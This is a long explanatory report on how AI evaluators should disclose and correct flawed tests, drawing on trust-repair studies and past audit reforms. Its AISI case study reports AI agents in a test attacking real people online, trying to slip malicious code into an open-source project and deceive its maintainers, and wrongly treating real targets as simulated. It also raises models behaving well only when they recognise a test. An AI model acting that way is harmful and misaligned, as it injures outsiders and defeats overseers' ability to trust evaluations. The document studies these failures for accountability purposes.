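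The first public statement should separate what Larkfield has confirmed from what it suspects and what it doesn't know, and give a date for the next update. Evidence that outsiders can check is more useful than an assurance, so it helped that LMArena released many of the contests behind Llama 4's score. Early statements often explain too much. Blaming "an isolated coding error" implies that the company has looked for other errors. If it reports "no sign of misuse", readers need to know how thoroughly it looked.

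Whether to rerun the test or withdraw it depends on the flaw. Larkfield still has the answers and can regrade them. If the questions had leaked into the model's training data, regrading wouldn't help, and Larkfield would have to withdraw the test. Larkfield should write down the new marking rules before regrading, or staff could keep adjusting the program until they liked the score. A hasty replacement can repeat the fault, as OpenAI found when it replaced one coding benchmark with another that had similar defects.

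Finally, Larkfield should mark the correction on every page that carries the 21%, including the system card and the launch announcement, and ask others who quoted the score to do the same. It should keep the old score visible beside the new one, with the date and reason for the correction. Epoch AI's "Flawed" label on its SWE-bench Verified page is a simple example. If a company quietly replaces the file, earlier readers have no way to learn that they were misinformed. If it announces the correction only in a new post, people will keep finding the old claim. Larkfield should post a one-line warning at once, even though the final figure may take time.

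### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 AISI had to respond to a failure in one of its own tests. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, one established and one new, to compare the networks as tests of hacking skill. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

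The incident discredited the assumption that AISI could run a dangerous test without affecting anyone outside it. It also exposed faults in the test, though it didn't discredit a published score.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no system for monitoring this test as it ran, so it found the activity through general security monitoring.

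Before it published anything, AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had reached, and AISI contacted other affected parties. It then published a summary and a longer technical report on 4 August, a week after the alert.

#### Counting the runs

The overall rate was 10 runs in 122, about 8%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs in 43, or 21%, for the company's own Claude Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

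If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 11% to 35%, but they weren't fully independent because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected clusters rather than separate incidents, and warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The 21% rate is not an estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave in ordinary use, where its situation and safeguards would be different.

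#### The causes AISI gave

AISI attributes the incident to several factors. The agents were persistent, and some had misconfigured instructions that made them think no permitted solution existed. They had open internet access with no live monitoring, and nobody had specifically told them not to attack or deceive people online. AISI notes that the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, since agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

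AISI had already had a warning from an earlier security alert, which also involved a broken task and a persistent model. It had described that alert in its report on cheating, published on 21 July, four days before the activity began. AISI acknowledges that it responded slowly to the growing risk of open internet access, writing that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

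### What the disclosure did well

AISI reported its own failure within a week, told affected people first and accepted responsibility for choices that had made the incident possible. It promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design before resuming its riskiest tests. These promises were specific enough that people could later ask whether AISI had kept them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made the changes and that most testing could resume.

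AISI also wrote in its August report that it couldn't be certain when an agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic had been less cautious a few days earlier, on 30 July, when it disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It called them closer to operational failures and reported that the models appeared to have thought their targets were part of a simulation.

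By September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the models' own statements, and said its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly. Speed also affected the incident count. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

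Anthropic was still right to disclose early, because the owners of the affected systems needed to know. Its mistake was to state its explanation of the models' behaviour as confidently as the fact of the intrusions. AISI had less to retract because its wording was more cautious.

### What remained in AISI's hands

AISI designed the test, discovered the failure, decided which actions to count among the 19, assessed the harm, and chose when to start again. It also searched for earlier cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages. Anthropic's missing transcripts show why an outsider should check how AISI chose those transcripts as well as what it found in them.

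Wording can shift when one organisation controls the account, as AISI's statements about harm show. In August, AISI reported that its investigation had found no resulting real-world harm, and added that some actions had had a limited real-world effect. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Further work may justify the stronger statement, but failing to find harm does not establish that none occurred. Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations", which is compatible with both of AISI's statements but leaves a different impression.

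AISI had outside help with its security changes from the National Cyber Security Centre, though that is also a UK government body. Anthropic also applied pressure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then asked every organisation running such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices, including confirming that a task can be solved and stating what the model must not do. These rules address real faults in AISI's test, but they also let a company set conditions for its evaluators.

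The most important outside check was to be a review by METR. When AISI announced the review on 4 August, the two organisations were still deciding what it would cover. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) still described it as a future review on 24 October, more than three weeks after AISI had announced that most testing could resume. AISI therefore judged its repairs good enough without waiting for METR's findings. It may have been right, since months without testing would also carry risks, but it could have let METR examine the new safeguards before using them and left the longer investigation until later.

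METR's separate agreement with Anthropic, which covers Anthropic's own incidents, has firmer terms. METR gets eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

### Two accounts in October

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had behaved as it did. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

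This matters for judging AISI's first list of causes, much of which concerned the set-up. A broken task and an open connection gave the model an opportunity, but they don't explain why it took one it could recognise as harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model writes that it thinks it is in a simulation.

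AISI stood to look better if Anthropic's model was mainly to blame, and Anthropic if AISI's test was. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first comment was about the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" AI agents. Yet by October both organisations accepted that Mythos 5 had behaved worst of the models compared and that newer models behaved much better. Their agreement is more credible than either account alone because each had conceded something against its own interest.

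Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why the newer models had improved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought better training might have contributed, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised the test. Anthropic's explanation is the more convenient one for the company, and nobody can rule out AISI's yet. Newer models also aren't always better. On 28 September, for example, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

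### Whether such a response restores trust

No poll has measured what the incident did to public trust in AISI. People who follow AI reacted partly to how many cases there had been. Willison introduced the August report with "It happened again", and The Record wrote that recent disclosures had rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A careful report can therefore reach readers who have already lost patience with other organisations.

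The closest experiments apply to AI by analogy. They concern psychology's replication crisis, the discovery that many well-known findings did not hold up when researchers repeated the studies. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2020), in *Replication crisis = trust crisis?*, told 484 people about a study and an attempt to repeat it. People rated the strength of the evidence and the trustworthiness of the researchers lower when the attempt failed and higher when it succeeded. It made no meaningful difference whether the original laboratory or a different one repeated the study.

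That last result suggests that an outside review may not be enough to win back the public. Most Americans tell pollsters they want independent experts to test AI, but participants in Hendriks and colleagues' study gave almost no extra credit for independence when they judged a particular result. An outside review is still worth having because it can find errors that the original team missed. Its organisers may have to explain why independence matters, since readers may not infer this from the reviewer's name.

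In *No Replication, No Trust?*, a set of five studies with 1,451 people, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) tried more directly to repair the damage. Learning that few findings could be replicated lowered people's trust in psychology. The researchers then tried telling people that psychologists had become more transparent, explaining why replications fail, and reporting that replicability had recovered. None of these detectably restored trust. The third result is especially discouraging because reporting that replicability has recovered resembles an AI company announcing that its tests now work.

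These studies could have missed modest benefits, as Wingen and colleagues acknowledge. On average each had about 290 people. If a study of that size compares two equal groups, the smallest difference that it has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 / 145) ≈ 0.33

standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the typical spread of people's answers. On a five-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 0.9, that comes to 0.3 of a point. A message that raised trust by 0.1 of a point would usually have gone undetected, though across a whole population it might still be worth sending.

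For *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, Anvari and Lakens (2019) divided 1,129 people, mostly Europeans, into four groups. One learned about failed replications, another also learned about questionable research practices, and a third learned about both and about proposed reforms. The fourth learned about none of these. All three informed groups trusted past research less than the fourth group did. Strangely, only the group that had read about reforms trusted future research significantly less than the fourth group did.

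The three informed groups didn't differ significantly from one another in their trust in future research, so the study gives no good evidence that hearing about reforms lowered trust. Hearing about them may have made the problem seem more serious, or the difference may be chance.

### Why other studies found a benefit

Two later papers are more encouraging. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with a total of 702 participants, who found researchers more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work and intended to reform. In the second study, much of the difference came from a penalty for researchers who showed no self-criticism. Participants also trusted researchers more if they committed to reforms and less if they rejected them.

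Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science*, studied 390 people and used a video that explained psychology's reforms more fully than the short texts in earlier experiments. Unlike in those experiments, information about reforms raised trust. The sample was not much larger than in a typical study by Wingen and colleagues, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain the different result.

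Length may explain part of it. A sentence announcing greater transparency gives readers little reason to change their minds, whereas a longer account can show what researchers used to do, what they do now and how the change would prevent the old mistake. But we can't tell from a single video whether the extra information mattered or people just liked the presentation. Detail helps only the people who read it, and most of the public will never read AISI's technical report.

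The studies also asked about different things. Trust in past research ought to fall when people learn that much of it was unreliable, and a reform that began last year can't make old findings true. Larkfield should hope to persuade people of its next score, if the new tests deserve it, rather than try to restore belief in its 21%. Altenmüller and colleagues asked about individual researchers, whom people can admire for admitting a mistake while still doubting the work. This fits the retraction studies, in which a self-report protected a scientist's earlier papers but not the withdrawn one.

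The choice of comparison group matters as much. Anvari and Lakens compared people who had heard bad news and a remedy with people who had heard neither, so the remedy counted as a success only if it undid all the damage. Altenmüller and colleagues compared researchers who responded well with researchers who responded badly. The second comparison fits Larkfield once a flaw is public, because it can then choose only how to respond. The first is closer to the decision a company faces when nobody else has found the flaw, and it suggests that disclosing the flaw may reduce trust.

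On balance, the evidence supports full disclosure and visible self-criticism over defensiveness, but it gives no reason to expect trust to return to its old level. A short notice about new procedures will probably do very little to repair trust.

### Apology, denial and silence

People respond differently to a failure of competence, meaning a lack of skill or care, and a failure of integrity, meaning dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) compared apologies and denials after accusations of each. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant whom a former employer had accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In one version the accountant was accused of misunderstanding the tax rules, and in the other of breaking them on purpose to please a client. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, and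 a denial worked better when it was dishonesty.

An apology admits guilt and promises to do better. People readily accept that a competent person can make a mistake, so after a failure of competence the promise can outweigh the admission. But they tend to see one dishonest act as evidence of a dishonest person, and then the admission does more damage than the promise can undo. Similarly, retractions for misconduct hurt scientists more than retractions for honest mistakes did.

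This is dangerous advice for a company that has been dishonest, because it seems to recommend lying. Lying is also risky as a strategy. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues also found that an apology worked better than a denial when later evidence showed guilt, and a denial worked better when it showed innocence. Logs, saved answers or former employees could contradict an AI company's denial months later. The experiments also measured only whether people trusted the accountant, and a successful false denial leaves people relying on a company that doesn't deserve their trust.

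A company that doesn't yet know whether its staff were dishonest has a harder problem. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested a refusal to confirm or deny an accusation. The refusal did about as badly as an apology when the accusation was dishonesty, and about as badly as a denial when it was incompetence. Larkfield should still accept some loss of trust, because a denial before anyone has read the records could turn out to be false. It can at least explain why it has no answer yet and who will look for one. That tells people more than "no comment" would, though no experiment here tested whether it helps.

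In *When more blame is better than less* (2006), Kim, Dirks and colleagues found that an apology for incompetence worked better when the person accepted full responsibility than when they partly blamed circumstances, while the reverse was true after dishonesty. In its report on what was mainly a failure of competence, AISI accepted that it had reassessed the risk too slowly, but also pointed out that its choices were common practice in the field. Other evaluators needed to know that they might have the same problem, but by these findings, pointing this out may have weakened the apology.

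Larkfield can apologise at once for the carelessness it has confirmed, and leave the question of dishonesty to someone with access to the records. Its first statement might read:

> An outside researcher has shown that our grading program cut off answers after 150 words. We have checked, and this is correct. Our published score of 21% on questions about dangerous viruses was wrong. Regrading the same answers gives 58%. We should have read a sample of the graded answers before we launched the model, and we are sorry that we didn't. We switched on extra safeguards this morning. We ask readers not to rely on the 21%, or on our conclusion that the model needed no extra protection. We don't yet know whether anyone here noticed the fault before the launch, whether the cut-off also lowered the human specialists' score of 45%, or how it affected last year's model. We have locked the test records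 and staff messages. An outside reviewer will have full access to them and will publish the findings without needing our approval. We will name the reviewer by Friday and publish an update in two weeks, even if we still don't have all the answers.

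## Choosing institutional reforms: what past scandals show

Larkfield has promised to name an outside reviewer by Friday. Whoever it picks, people will ask whether the reviewer is independent, which is really five questions:

1. Who appoints the checker? A company that can choose its checker can choose a lenient one.
2. Who pays? A checker who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client.
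3. What may the checker see? An honest reviewer can still miss a fault in records that nobody handed over.
4. Who controls publication? A client that can edit or delay a report can bury the worst of it.
5. Who checks the checker? If nobody ever takes a second look, careless checking costs nothing.

After scandals in pollution control, accounting, finance and climate science, institutions answered these questions in very different ways.

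| Case | Who appoints | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who controls publication | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory auditors in Gujarat, India, in a 2009–2010 trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant, on three visits a year | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | Engineering colleges remeasure a sample |
| PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A levy on public companies and brokers | The auditors' working files | PCAOB, but some criticisms stay private if the auditor fixes the problem within a year | The SEC |
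| Credit rating agencies after 2008 | The seller of the debt | The seller of the debt | Largely what the seller supplies | The agency, though the seller can shop around first | The SEC |
| Two university inquiries after Climategate | The university under suspicion | The same university | Emails, papers and interviews with staff | The inquiries, though the university read one report early | A parliamentary committee, afterwards |
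| Berkeley Earth, a critic's reanalysis of temperature records | Nobody; the team appointed itself | Private donors | Public weather records | The team | Anyone, using its published data and programs |

Whether a reform improved conduct and whether it restored trust need separate evidence, and few studies of these reforms have measured both. These cases apply to AI only by analogy.

### The Gujarat experiment

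The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required many of its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

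The scheme already had several safeguards that people often propose after a scandal. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

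#### How the trial worked

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
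- **Rechecks.** Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges couldn't audit this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

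To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

d = (auditor's reading − recheck) / standard deviation of the rechecks

and averaged the results for water and for air separately, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the rechecks exactly scored zero, and one who understated pollution scored below zero.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants in the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with plants' actual emissions in both groups.

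#### What happened to the reports

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors also favoured readings just inside the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than very low ones. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The reform reduced the auditors' share to 39%, still above the 14% found in rechecks.

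Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so the reform is unlikely to have succeeded by attracting more honest firms. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, but adjusting for the kinds of plant that didn't file hardly changed the findings on false compliance.

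#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance.

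The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all the improvement, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring serious penalties.

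The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. It depends partly on a few very high readings in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think those readings were real, because the plants had records of violations. But J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader and firmer than it was.

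#### Which part worked

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who earn more can still invent readings if nobody rechecks their work. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their own auditors.

Some separate evidence supports the bonuses. Reported pollution in the reformed system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. The researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so another change at that point could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system reported more accurately after one of their plants had been rechecked.

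The regulator was confident enough in the new system to adopt it, though the trial didn't measure trust. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade over time, for example if the people doing rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

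India's government has since adopted part of the idea. National rules issued in August 2025 require auditors to be chosen at random. They also bar auditors from projects where they have personal or financial links, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students, criticises the rules for letting a government officer's report override an auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. Random assignment is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, but nobody in Gujarat tested it separately from the other changes.

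### Inspecting the auditors

The American energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts from investors, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* notes that American auditors had regulated themselves for more than 50 years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. It inspects auditors with many public clients every year and those with few every three years.

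Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The main change was that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting auditors, so research on the PCAOB is mostly evidence about inspection.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the stock market to measure whether investors believed companies' accounts. When a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price should rise further if investors trust the figures. In a simple model, investors revise their estimate of a company's value by

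V / (V + N) × the surprise

where V is their uncertainty about the company's real performance and N is the amount of error they expect in its accounts, both measured as variances. If V and N are equal, investors act on half of the surprise. If better auditing halves N, they act on two-thirds of it.

The new system reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the date of the first inspections. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare companies already under oversight with those not yet under it. A general recovery of confidence after Enron should have affected both groups. The researchers found that once oversight began, investors responded more strongly to earnings news and traded more in response to annual reports.

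This is good evidence that inspection raised trust, at least among investors. It is weaker evidence that audits improved, because investors might respond merely to knowing that a regulator was watching. But investors lose money when they believe bad accounts, so they have more reason than most people to check whether the regulator does its job well. Members of the public who hear that someone has inspected an AI evaluator have less information and may react less, or for worse reasons.

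Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees leaked confidential information to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff used the leaked lists to improve the files before the inspectors arrived, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Auditors could have abused Gujarat's rechecks in the same way if they had known which readings the colleges were going to repeat.

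### When the client goes on paying

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-based investments that later failed. The bank selling an investment chose the agency and paid it, much as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the payments mattered. Griffin and Tang studied one rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team handling new business. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study randomly assigned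 who paid, but both fit the result from Gujarat.

The reforms left that arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge clients upfront, which weakened the link between an agency's fee and a favourable rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated, and gave the SEC more power to examine the agencies. The Senate had voted for a stronger measure, in which a public board would have chosen the agency that gave a complex investment its first rating. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

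It is hard to tell whether these changes made ratings more honest, because they applied to all the major agencies at about the same time, while markets were recovering and banks were selling far fewer of the riskiest products. The agencies' continued success isn't good evidence of trust either, because many investment funds must use ratings under their own rules. Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. If a checker is hard to reform, relying on it for fewer decisions limits the damage from its next mistake.

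### The inquiries after Climategate

Three British inquiries reported on the Climategate emails between March and July 2010, and all largely cleared the scientists. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) on 31 March, 30 days after its hearing. The University of East Anglia set up the other two inquiries. Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, led a panel on the integrity of the scientists' research, and Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, led a review of their conduct.

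Oxburgh's panel of seven examined 11 papers from more than 20 years of work and spent about 15 person-days at the University of East Anglia. The university's *Report of the International Panel* says the panel saw no evidence of deliberate malpractice and found "a small group of dedicated if slightly disorganised researchers". The panel was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had not worked closely with professional statisticians.

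*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) took longer and was more critical. It concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, but found a consistent failure to be open. The director, Phil Jones, had written in 2005 that if critics learned of the Freedom of Information Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone." In January 2007, the university logged a request for the list of weather stations behind its temperature record, which it at first refused. It released the list that October. The review also judged that the graph behind the phrase "hide the decline" was misleading, because its caption didn't explain how the scientists had cut off and joined the data.

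The most persuasive part of Russell's report is a test that any competent researcher could repeat, so readers have to take very little on trust. Critics had accused the scientists of withholding temperature data and adjusting it to exaggerate warming. Russell's team downloaded raw records from public archives, wrote its own program in less than two days, and got nearly the same temperature curve, with or without adjustments. This showed that the scientists couldn't have kept the raw data from anyone and that their adjustments hadn't created the warming trend.

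#### Complaints about independence

In January 2011, the new Commons committee that reviewed the inquiries said that Oxburgh's five-page report "reads like an executive summary" and didn't explain the choice of papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Climategate inquiries criticised* (2011). The committee criticised Russell for taking evidence in private and for letting the university read his report before publication. It was also dissatisfied that he hadn't fully investigated whether staff had deleted emails to avoid releasing them. It had only the vice-chancellor's verbal assurance that the emails still existed.

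The complaint about the papers is serious. Oxburgh's panel reported that the 11 papers "were selected on the advice of the Royal Society", Britain's national academy of sciences. But McIntyre (2010), in *Who Chose the Eleven?*, published a letter in which the university said one of its own professors, Trevor Davies, had compiled the list in consultation with others. McIntyre was a long-standing critic of the scientists, but the letter came from the university. The panel could ask for other material, and did, so the list may not have affected its verdict. Even so, the panel's report gave readers the impression that outsiders had chosen the sample.

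Russell had a reasonable defence for holding the interviews in private. His team published notes of them, along with most of the roughly 100 written submissions, and based its findings on facts that others could check. It interviewed university staff but not their critics, arguing that fairness required a hearing only for people it might criticise. This protected the accused but gave the people who knew the objections best no chance to challenge the staff's answers.

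Neither the Oxburgh nor the Russell inquiry set out to decide whether the science was right. UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011) records the committee's view that the Oxburgh panel's purpose seemed to shift from the integrity of the science to the integrity of the scientists. Apart from Russell's short reanalysis, neither inquiry gave an answer to people who wanted to know whether the world was warming as fast as the scientists said.

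Graham Stringer, the only member of the 2011 committee who had also served on the previous one, proposed a passage criticising the university for excluding reputable scientists critical of the research and for appointing some people with possible conflicts of interest. His colleagues rejected it. The committee endorsed both inquiries' recommendations and said it was time to "move on".

Doubters drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that opposes much climate policy, said the committee had shown the inquiries to be "deficient and biased", in a statement that Probe International republished as *Flawed ‘Climategate’ inquiries failed to restore confidence in UK climate science* (2011). The statement overstated the committee's findings, but the flaws it relied on were real. The foundation had already published *Climategate Inquiries*,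 Montford's long attack on the inquiries.

The university did change its conduct somewhat. *‘Time to move on’: government committee on email hack enquiries reports* describes it hiring staff to put more than 20 years of data in one place after the inquiries called for better access. There is no sign that trust recovered much, and among Americans it was still below its 2008 level in May 2011.

### The review of the IPCC

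The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, was also under pressure over Climategate and over a false statement in its 2007 report about how soon the Himalayan glaciers could disappear. In March 2010, its chair and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures.

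The IPCC's chair helped commission the review, but the reviewers came from outside the IPCC and had a specific task. IPCC (2010) lists the procedures they were to examine, including quality control of data, the use of sources that had not been peer reviewed, and the handling of comments from experts and governments. These procedures should have caught the glacier error. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) recommended reforms, including an executive committee that could act between the IPCC's full meetings. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) reports that the council also called for greater transparency, more attention to alternative views and better communication.

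The IPCC created the executive committee in 2011 and adopted a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. The review clearly influenced these changes, since they followed its recommendations closely. It is much less certain that they reduced errors or increased trust, because there is no similar body without a review to compare the IPCC with, and critics were reading its later reports more closely.

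### A reanalysis led by a critic

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised some well-known climate research and doubted the quality of the temperature records. In 2010 he helped start Berkeley Earth, a project to rebuild the land temperature record from the original measurements. Its donors included a foundation linked to Charles Koch, an industrialist who had funded opposition to climate policy. In October 2011 the team reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to what the existing records showed. The team also published its data and code.

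A favourable verdict from a critic deserves more weight than one from a friend. Suppose that a friendly inquiry clears 95% of honest researchers and 60% of dishonest ones, while a critic clears 80% of the honest and only 10% of the dishonest. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Belief that the researchers are honest | After a friendly inquiry clears them | After a critic clears them |
|---|---|---|
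| 50% beforehand | 61% | 89% |
| 10% beforehand | 15% | 47% |

A friendly inquiry barely shifts the views of people who start out suspicious, even when its verdict is correct and they reason well. A critic can shift their views a lot, though in these invented figures the most suspicious people still end up just short of even odds.

Doubters can also change their opinion of the critic. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular website critical of climate science, said before the results came out that he would accept them whatever they were. He later objected to the team's methods and to its decision to publicise the work before peer review. Others argued that Muller had never been much of a sceptic. Anyone who accepts that argument is back in the table's middle column and will find the verdict far less persuasive.

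Berkeley Earth tested the temperature record itself, which Oxburgh's panel had not been asked to do. It did not examine the deleted emails or refused requests for data, so it gave no reassurance to people who were mainly worried about the scientists' conduct. As evidence about trust, it is only one case, and no survey isolated its effect on opinion. Its best feature may be that people who distrusted Muller could use the published data and programs to look for his mistakes, which would have helped under any leader.

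### Good evidence and common practice

| Feature | Did conduct improve? | Did trust recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, rechecks and bonuses, used together | Yes; strong evidence from a randomised trial | Not measured |
| Regular inspection of checkers by a public body | Probably; indirect evidence | Yes, among investors; fairly strong evidence |
| Certification, rotation and penalties, while the client chooses and pays | Not enough; false reports were common in Gujarat | Regulators, auditors and plants all distrusted the reports |
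| Upfront fees and limits on side business, while the client chooses and pays | Unknown; no clean comparison | Unknown |
| A single inquiry set up by the accused institution | Somewhat; better archiving after Climategate | Little sign of it |
| An outside review of procedures | Procedures changed; effect on errors unknown | Unknown |
| A reanalysis by a critic, with open data | Not what it tested | Plausible for undecided people; one case |

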